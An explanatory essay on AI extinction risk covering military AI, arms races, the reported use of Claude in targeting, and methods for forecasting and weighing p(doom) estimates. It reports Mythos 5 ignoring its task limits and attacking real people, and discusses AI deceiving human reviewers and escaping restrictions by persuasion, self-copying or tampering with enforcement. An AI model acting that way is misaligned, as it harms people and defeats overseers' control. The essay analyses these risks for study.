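Training for war could also teach an AI strategy and deception, which would help it take control. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz, cited in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023), expects most military AI to be used in areas such as logistics and training. During the first Gulf War, American forces used a program called DART to plan transport and supplies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had repaid 30 years of investment in AI.

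### Access to weapons

An AI built into a military network might have weapons from the start, whereas one built by a company would have to acquire them. Many weapons already act without a human decision. Dozens of countries have ships with guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and torpedoes have steered themselves towards the sound of their targets since the Second World War. None of these weapons can plan, so autonomy in a weapon is not by itself a step towards AI takeover.

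Maas and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They judged this unlikely in the near term because such weapons cost too much and countries could not produce enough of them. Extinction would take about 8,000 times as many deaths as their minimum for a catastrophe.

They consider combining AI with nuclear weapons significantly more dangerous, and outline six ways it could lead to nuclear escalation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions as a precedent, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

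Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and outsiders can't easily inspect launch systems to check. Keeping people in charge also offers little protection against an AI that deceives them, since a president who launches missiles because of a false warning has still made the decision. But RAND found that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every warhead, so giving an AI access to nuclear weapons raises the risk of mass death more than the risk of extinction.

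### Rivalry and testing

Rendall and colleagues argue that developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they ignore safety. Each side in a race therefore has a reason to skip tests, even if both would prefer that neither did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two evenly matched states are racing to build AGI. The winner's AGI has a 5% chance of escaping control if the winner tested it thoroughly, and a 20% chance if the winner skipped the tests. A state that skips the tests while its rival does them wins 70% of the time. Each state values a controlled AGI of its own at 1, a controlled AGI in its rival's hands at 0.3, and loss of control at 0.

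| Who tests | Chance that people lose control | Average score for this state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states | 5% | 0.62 |
| Only the rival | 15.5% | 0.65 |
| Only this state | 15.5% | 0.45 |
| Neither state | 20% | 0.52 |

Each state scores higher if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. But when both skip them, both score lower than if both had tested, and the danger is four times as great. The incentive to skip the tests depends on how much the states fear each other. If each thought its rival's success three quarters as good as its own, it would score higher by testing, whatever the rival did.

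Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. But companies also race one another, so military rivalry raises the risk only through the extra haste it causes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would let it spend time on alignment when it mattered most. This could work if a state was well ahead and chose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China wouldn't start a war to prevent an American victory. They also see little concern in the Trump administration about whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

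### Secrecy

The public knows a good deal about Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real people because Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published reports on them. A military laboratory could classify a similar incident, and outside researchers could not then find the cause or look for the same fault elsewhere. Secrecy makes it harder for a more careless group to copy a dangerous system. But Maas and colleagues found in 2023 that many armed forces lacked clear ethical or safety standards for buying and developing AI, so their own checks might not replace outside scrutiny.

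A military can withhold the findings of an investigation for months. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US officials told reporters that American forces were involved. In July, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It still hadn't done so in late November.

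### Large projects and military discipline

If an argument from the 2010 debate over Goertzel's essay is right, a state project might be safer than a small team. One participant said that AGI researchers, who knew how hard the work was, expected something like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Such a project could pay for a lot of safety work. But the participant thought AGI might instead come from a few people who found the last missing idea, as powered flight did at Kitty Hawk. They would have no money to spare for safety, so the participant thought it important to press for precautions early.

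The Manhattan Project took some dangers seriously. Its physicists calculated whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere before they tested one. But two of the project's physicists died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core, so a large budget didn't ensure that people worked carefully.

The comparison has also changed since 2010, because the leading AI developers are now large companies that can pay for safety research if they choose to. A state project would therefore be safer only if it devoted more of its effort to safety than the companies do, or if it replaced several competing companies with one careful project. Replacing them with a single national project could still provoke a rival state into starting its own. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which may make small teams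 important again.

Military discipline is another possible advantage. Armed forces need weapons that follow orders, and they have rules about who may fire and when. Maas and colleagues mention that militaries often expect more robust products than ordinary consumers do, and that accidents with early systems can slow deployment. A general would have good reason to reject an AI that, like Mythos 5, ignored the limits of its task.

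But soldiers obey partly out of loyalty and fear of punishment, and nobody knows whether training gives an AI anything that works as reliably. Discipline is more likely to help through the people who check an AI's work, and the Iran war severely tested those checks. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform powered by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer reviewing all of them in that time, without a break, would have had less than 90 seconds for each. The actual review time is unknown, because many people can review targets at once and some of the work could have been done before the war.

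Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the people who review targets have very little time, and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. Lewis thinks that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Overwhelmed crews made terrible mistakes before AI, too, as when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

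### Armed forces that use commercial models

Armed forces already use commercial AI models. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude is part of the Pentagon's targeting platform. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab, Iran. Nothing public shows whether Claude recommended the school as a target, summarised a document about it, or had no part in the strike.

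Vals AI, which evaluates models, later ran simulated targeting trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran a military target between 69% and 72% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The test is evidence that a leading model can make this kind of mistake, but it isn't evidence that Claude made it in February, because Opus 5.5 came out months after the strike.

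According to press reports cited by O'Connor, the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If the intelligence was wrong, even an AI that cared about children could have recommended the school as a target. The strike is therefore poor evidence of indifference, but it suggests that people may fail to stop a system's mistakes when they act on its output very quickly.

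The other side can also use commercial models. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. A company can therefore end up supplying both sides of a war without either side directing its research.

The Pentagon also wants many more machines for AI to control. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November about a planned headquarters that would unite the American military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon aims to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the headquarters operating by 1 October. Creating such a command requires approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress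 doesn't act. The command's mission is to build and maintain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons, with no mention of AGI. The plan is good evidence that there will be more weapons for AI to control, but almost no evidence that the Pentagon is trying to build a superintelligence.

International rules might limit that access. In Geneva on 21 November, the 128 countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They agreed to "elaborate" the instrument because some objected to the word "negotiate". Most of the states favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision needs consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous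 weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to those two countries. Even a strict treaty on these weapons would leave states free to train an AGI, as long as they kept it away from the banned weapons.

### States that direct a laboratory

A government might prefer to take over a successful laboratory rather than start its own, because the laboratory would already have the staff, computers and trained models. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, imagines the US government using emergency powers to seize OpenAI in 2027. In this scenario, American and Chinese AGIs gain control of their countries' defences and destroy each other in 2030. Their conflict ruins almost all advanced technology and sets civilisation back to the seventeenth century, but people survive because the AGIs can't directly harm humans.

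Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI while averting the dangers to humanity. The article is evidence that a military press takes these questions seriously, but it doesn't report a plan to seize anything. A government could also direct a laboratory less openly, through contracts or secret orders. The first visible signs might be that the laboratory restricted what its staff could publish or stopped selling some models to the public. A company might make the same changes for its own reasons, so they would be weak evidence of government direction unless officials had also taken control of decisions about training.

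### States that build AGI themselves

In the 1980s, the United States tried to build full machine intelligence through its Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years. Maas and colleagues cite it as an overambitious project that still advanced the field. The initiative shows that a government may pursue AGI long before it knows how to build one, and that wanting and funding AGI may not be enough to produce it.

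In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to start a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The Trump administration talks about winning the AI race, but it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government wholly committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

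China is among the leading investors in military AI, and its commentators expect AI to improve almost every part of military operations, according to Maas and colleagues. But that doesn't mean it is building AGI, and Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously acting in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who says that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China wants to get there first. Some of them may believe the story, but technology companies that lobby for it may have something to gain. If American officials act on it, China could feel forced to race.

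A secret project might leave no public signs. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a state was building AGI in secret, and that such a project would stay hidden 60% of the time. After finding no sign of one, that person should lower the 20% only to

(0.2 × 0.6) / ((0.2 × 0.6) + 0.8) = 13%

Leading models need a lot of computing hardware, which is hard to hide, so 60% may be too high. If it were 20%, the answer would be about 5%.

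On this evidence, armed forces will almost certainly keep using commercial models. It is quite plausible that a government would direct an AI laboratory if AI becomes decisive in war. A government looks less likely to build AGI from scratch, mainly because companies are so far ahead.

### How military development changes the forecast

The table shows how each finding or argument would change the factors in the chain from building AGI to extinction.

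| Finding or argument | Factor | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| States pay for AGI or race to build it | Someone builds AGI | Up |
| A race leads to war over chip factories or data centres | Someone builds AGI | Down, at least for a time |
| AI has more weapons within reach and people have little time to review its advice | It takes control | Up |
| Rivalry and secrecy reduce testing | It takes control, and it is indifferent | Up |
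| Training teaches an AI to want people defeated | It is indifferent | Down, because it becomes hostile instead |
| A large project pays for good safety work | It takes control, and it is indifferent | Down |
| States obey rules on autonomous and nuclear weapons | It takes control | Slightly down |

None of these has much effect on the last factor, the chance that everyone dies once an indifferent AI is in control. Such an AI could build whatever weapons it needed, so it would hardly matter whether an army had already given it some. War matters more when an AI cares slightly about people, because two rival military AGIs would be in a good position to start the kind of war between AIs that Christiano worries about.

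Suppose Boris, who put the chance of extinction by an indifferent AI at 0.324%, becomes certain that armed forces will try to build AGI. He raises the chance that someone builds it from 60% to 80%, and doubles the chance that it takes control from 3% to 6%. He leaves the chance that it is indifferent at 20% and the chance that everyone then dies at 90%. His new forecast is

0.80 × 0.06 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.86%

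That is almost three times as high as before, but still below 1%. He might also think that military training gives an AI that takes control a 5% chance of being hostile to all of humanity, and that a hostile AI would certainly kill everyone. This adds 0.80 × 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.24%, and brings his total for both routes to 1.1%. To reach 10% without changing his view of AI motives, he would have to believe that an AGI had more than a 50% chance of taking control, and he couldn't conclude that just because an army had built it.

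## What probability estimates can and cannot show

Real forecasts differ even more than Anna's and Boris's invented ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from less than 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy). People in the field call such a figure a p(doom). The listed figures aren't strictly comparable, because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

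### Who gave which number

In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

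Another 661 researchers estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. But the answers differed less than the medians did, with 51% of researchers answering 10% or more to the narrow question and 47% to the broad one. People favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more.

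The 5% covers more than extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, nobody can tell how much of it refers to the death of every human, and there is some evidence that the share is low. Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result wasn't driven by a few activists, but it also means that many of the answers weren't based on much thought.

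AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ describes the results only as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that result does not show how likely they think extinction is.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction by itself in its tournament of June to October 2022. Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Part of this gap has nothing to do with AI, because the experts were more pessimistic in general. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

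The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel answered a different question in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
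| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Experts | 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

Unless people died out very slowly, extinction would involve losing more than 10% of them within some five-year period. The panel's 10% probability for such a loss is therefore roughly the highest probability of extinction that the median expert could consistently give, assuming rapid progress.

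Forecasters give much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The same panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and its experts 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. So a superforecaster who thinks extinction is unlikely may still expect AI to do serious harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

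Personal estimates vary even more in their terms. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's September 2026 figure of more than 10% within a decade, then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years too early. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

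The annual risk implied by an estimate depends on its deadline. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% would be about 1% a year and Williams's 70% about 33%. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100 would be 0.04% a year. Christiano gave no number that month, but he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

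Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the researchers' question beforehand, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

Agreement among estimates can also be misleading. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written. If so, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the human estimates behind it.

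### Multiplying premises

A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, as Anna and Boris did, instead of guessing the total. Critics have long said that this makes the danger look small. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a post that advised against donating to SIAI, called the case for a hard takeoff "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many separate claims must all be true. It listed five: rapid self-improvement is logically possible, it is physically possible, it is economically feasible, it is what AGI would do by default, and people will develop AGI quickly.

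The post supports some of these doubts with an analogy. If a hundred leading scientists and strategists went back in time with machine guns, they couldn't conquer the Roman Empire, because the Romans would adapt and the ammunition would run out. An AI would likewise depend on the civilisation around it. This is a fair point about a new AI with few resources, but a weaker one about an AI that people have already connected to factories and weapons. The post also assumes that developers could read an AI's plans in its algorithms, which they can't do reliably with today's models.

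Suppose each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance of all five would be

0.8⁵ = 33%

But anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible. If economic feasibility has an 80% chance, that figure already includes the chance that rapid self-improvement is impossible. The three claims about possibility and feasibility should therefore count once, and the answer is

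0.8³ = 51%

A long list of premises can make a conclusion look less likely just by naming the same doubt several times.

The usual reply is that several routes lead to extinction, and only one of them has to work. A hard takeoff isn't necessary, for instance, because AIs could gain power gradually. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with four steps that have a 70% chance. Any one route has a 24% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one does is

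1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)³ = 56%

If all three routes also require somebody to build AGI, and that has a 60% chance, the total falls to 34%. The critic is right that every shared step lowers the total, but the reply is also correct that multiplying the probabilities along one route gives only a minimum for the total. A forecaster has to judge which routes exist and which steps they share in order to choose between 24%, 34% and 56%.

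### When the average is not the typical case

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes the invention of AGI and ends in permanent disempowerment. The product of their average answers was 18.7%. Their direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The results are lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it. If four steps have a 60% chance and one has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise it.

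Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated risks. To calculate a geometric mean, you multiply *n* numbers together and take the *n*th root, so very small numbers pull it down a long way. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 1% or one where it is 49%. The geometric mean is 7%, but our chance of catastrophe is

(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 49%) = 25%

Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should therefore use the ordinary average. Bates picks the answers for each step independently, so the simulation changes how the risk is spread, but the average has to stay close to the original 18.7%.

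The simulations also probably do not represent possible worlds. A respondent who gives a step a 1% probability may simply be wrong, and mixing different people's answers produces combinations that nobody believes. Bates argues more convincingly that finding out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world would be very valuable. The most informative step was whether an AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower everyone. Respondents overall gave this a 57% probability, and those who considered themselves experts gave it 76%.

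### Choosing what to compare AGI with

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they are forecasting, and then adjust. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for forecasting the next fifty years.

| AGI compared with | What the figure measures | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| A new, much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.69% |
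| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.94% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, engineered diseases and other known threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The figure for a new species is more than 1,200 times the figure for known threats, so someone who thinks of AGI as a successor to humans will start out far more worried than someone who thinks of it as one more hazard.

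Judgement also enters within a class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimated rate depends on an assumption about rates that nobody has observed. Under the assumption Freitas-Groff uses, after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The estimated risk is 5% with nine such inventions and 0.5% with 99. Counting gunpowder, dynamite and nerve gas separately therefore gives a lower estimate than counting them as a single category, weapons.

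Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low figure. Combining the classes in different ways, he gets a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and expects AGI to control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have. He treats these results as a starting point. The range for extinction is too wide to settle much, but it counts against both near-certainty and complete dismissal. Both estimates also fit the view that people could lose control of most things and still survive.

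### Why nobody can keep score

We trust a weather forecaster because we can check whether it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. No such check is possible for estimates of human extinction, because extinction can happen only once, and every record people can consult comes from a world where it hasn't happened, however dangerous that world was.

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If people survive, Anna's forecast of 32.4% scores 0.105 and Boris's forecast of 0.324% scores 0.00001. Nobody could calculate the scores after extinction, so Boris's score is better whenever the two can be compared, and a forecaster who wanted a good score would forecast zero whatever the evidence.

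Betting has the same problem, because Anna could not collect if humanity went extinct. Boris could instead pay her now, and she would repay him with interest if humanity survives the next ten years. She could spend the money in the meantime, but she would still lose the bet in every future where anyone could check the result.

Even survival would teach us little about moderate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Suppose someone thinks each group is equally likely to be right, and 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The chance that the worried group was right falls only to

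0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9988) = 44%

A forecaster's record on nearer events can help a little in judging their estimate of extinction risk. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in 2025. This is a reason to trust them less about how fast AI improves. It is much weaker evidence that they are wrong about extinction, because they might have doubted that even a brilliant AI could kill everyone.

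### What divides people, and what moves them

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises on which each pair differed.

About 40% of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, and 26% were over what will happen. Only 19% were over present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Another 11% were over values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

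Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the language models might have misclassified some disagreements. But Koçak and colleagues note that the Forecasting Research Institute's project reached a similar conclusion by a very different method, months of direct discussion. That makes it more credible that the two sides have mostly the same goals but disagree about what will happen.

Those months of discussion produced little convergence. The 2022 tournament had already tried to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer with team debates and cash prizes, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't converge either. Participants who know the main arguments on both sides have little to learn from hearing them again, and would need evidence about the causes they disagree on.

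People who haven't studied the arguments are easier to persuade. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes his own case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026). In January 2025 he talked with Yudkowsky for three hours, and his main objection was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill people. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, meaning one that comes to mind immediately and that people who have studied the subject answered long ago.

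Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI. He admits he avoided reading about AI because he feared the moral responsibilities that believing in the danger might bring. That changed after Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He later read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and found it better than he expected.

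Gowers now takes the question more seriously than he did, but says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position on the risk. His change of mind is good evidence that some popular reasons for dismissing extinction don't hold up under much study. It is weaker evidence that extinction is likely, because his respect for Tsimerman and others also influenced him, and a sceptic might find good answers by studying the arguments further.

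He also gives a reason to act without a firm estimate of the total risk. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save an expected eight million lives. That calculation still requires a guess about how much difference mathematicians can make.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Shendruk objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific although no data support it. The wide spread of estimates, their sensitivity to question wording and the lack of any way to score their accuracy support both objections.

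AI Impacts replies that a government has to guess how much harm a technology will do, whether it rushes the technology or restrains it. AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide.

Which side is right depends on the policy. Suppose a measure would cost *L* lives, perhaps by delaying new medicines, and would cut the risk of extinction by a fraction *f*. If eight billion lives are at stake and *p* is the chance of extinction, the measure saves more lives than it costs when

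*p* × *f* × 8 billion > *L*

Safety checks that cut the risk by a hundredth but result in 10,000 deaths would be worthwhile if *p* is above 0.0125%. The tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38%, and AI experts, at 3%, would both accept them despite their eightfold disagreement, though LeCun would not. A long pause that halves the risk but results in 100 million deaths would be worthwhile only if *p* is above 2.5%. The superforecasters would reject it, and the AI experts would narrowly accept it.

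Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median of 3%, so another sample of AI experts might well have given a median too low to justify the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a strong reason not to use these estimates to justify the pause, but only a weak reason not to use them for the checks. For both policies, *f* and *L* are also guesses, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for each.

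A government can also turn down the pause without settling on an exact probability, such as 0.38%. It only has to believe that the risk is below 2.5% or reject some other part of the calculation.

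## What would count as an objective criterion

In November 2010, soon after Goertzel's essay appeared, a writer known as XiXiDu posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. XiXiDu wanted the Singularity Institute, or anyone else who believed the Scary Idea, to publish a concise, mathematical account of the reasoning behind it, with every probability and its source. The paper would also have to compare AI with other threats to humanity, count the harm that slower research might do, and say whether a superhuman mind would be dangerous without tools such as advanced nanotechnology. XiXiDu didn't expect numbers that would survive peer review, and mainly wanted formulas into which readers could put their own values.

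One commenter replied that no such mathematics existed. People could break the danger into parts and multiply their estimates for each, but every estimate would still be a rough, intuitive guess, and there would be no data until AGI either destroyed humanity or didn't. Another said that a made-up number is still made up after you run it through a formula. A third thought the paper wouldn't be useful but invited XiXiDu to write it. XiXiDu declined, citing a lack of education.

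Goertzel suspected the premises were so uncertain that a formal version of the argument would give a very wide range of probabilities for its conclusion, supporting neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI.

He was largely right. Carlsmith's 2021 chain of six probabilities is close to what XiXiDu wanted, and anyone can replace Carlsmith's numbers with their own. A later post, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests comparing views by putting your own numbers into other people's models. But a shared formula can only show people where they disagree, as it did for Anna and Boris, not which of them is right.

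A model that worked out the probabilities for itself would be much harder to build. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would need in order to test an argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. They list these requirements:

- The model can't treat ideas like "human" or "harm" as basic parts. If the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of defining them.
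- The AI must be able to dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have a way round its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself or tampering with whatever enforces them.
- The model's designers must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

For a rigorous result, experts would also have to prove which strategies were nearly the best, and each of the other requirements makes that harder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which uses rows of cells, is simple enough to solve, but it doesn't include people. Experiments can't easily replace a proof, because they might require building the AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real, although they think smaller parts of the problem might be manageable.

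That is a good reason not to wait for a proof, but people who disagree can still learn something from the same observation without one.

### Four conditions

An objective criterion is a test that would move people with opposed views. It has to meet four conditions:

1. **Fixed in advance.** Both sides write down what will count before they know the result.
2. **Read alike.** They agree on whether it happened and on which view it supports.
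3. **Much likelier under one view than the other.** A result that both views predict equally well can't help anyone choose between them.
4. **Observable in time.** The result arrives while people can still act on it.

A commenter on XiXiDu's post made the point behind the third condition. People naturally count anything that fits their view as support for it, but it supports that view only if it would be less likely under the alternatives.

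The likelihood ratio measures how much less likely. To use it, turn a probability into odds and multiply:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Suppose one person gives a 5% chance that AGI would cause human extinction, and another gives 90%. Their odds of extinction are 1 to 19 and 9 to 1. If both see evidence that is ten times more likely if AGI would cause extinction than if it wouldn't, their odds become 10 to 19 and 90 to 1. If the evidence is instead ten times more likely if AGI wouldn't cause extinction, their odds become 1 to 190 and 9 to 10.

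| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 90% |
| After evidence ten times likelier if the danger is real | 34% | 99% |
| After evidence ten times likelier if it isn't | 0.5% | 47% |

Both people move in the same direction but remain far apart. The sceptic would need three independent results of this strength to go above 90%, and the worried person would need two in the other direction to fall below 10%.

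Few tests are this strong in both directions. Such a test would need a 91% chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 9% chance if it isn't. Suppose the chances are 50% and 5% instead. An alarming result is still ten times more likely if the danger is real, but a reassuring one is only 1.9 times more likely if it isn't. A reassuring result would lower the sceptic's estimate only to 2.7% and the worried person's only to 83%. Before the test, the sceptic gives an alarming result a 7% chance and the worried person gives it 46%. If we average those two chances, we should expect the gap between their estimates of the danger to shrink from 85 percentage points to about 76.

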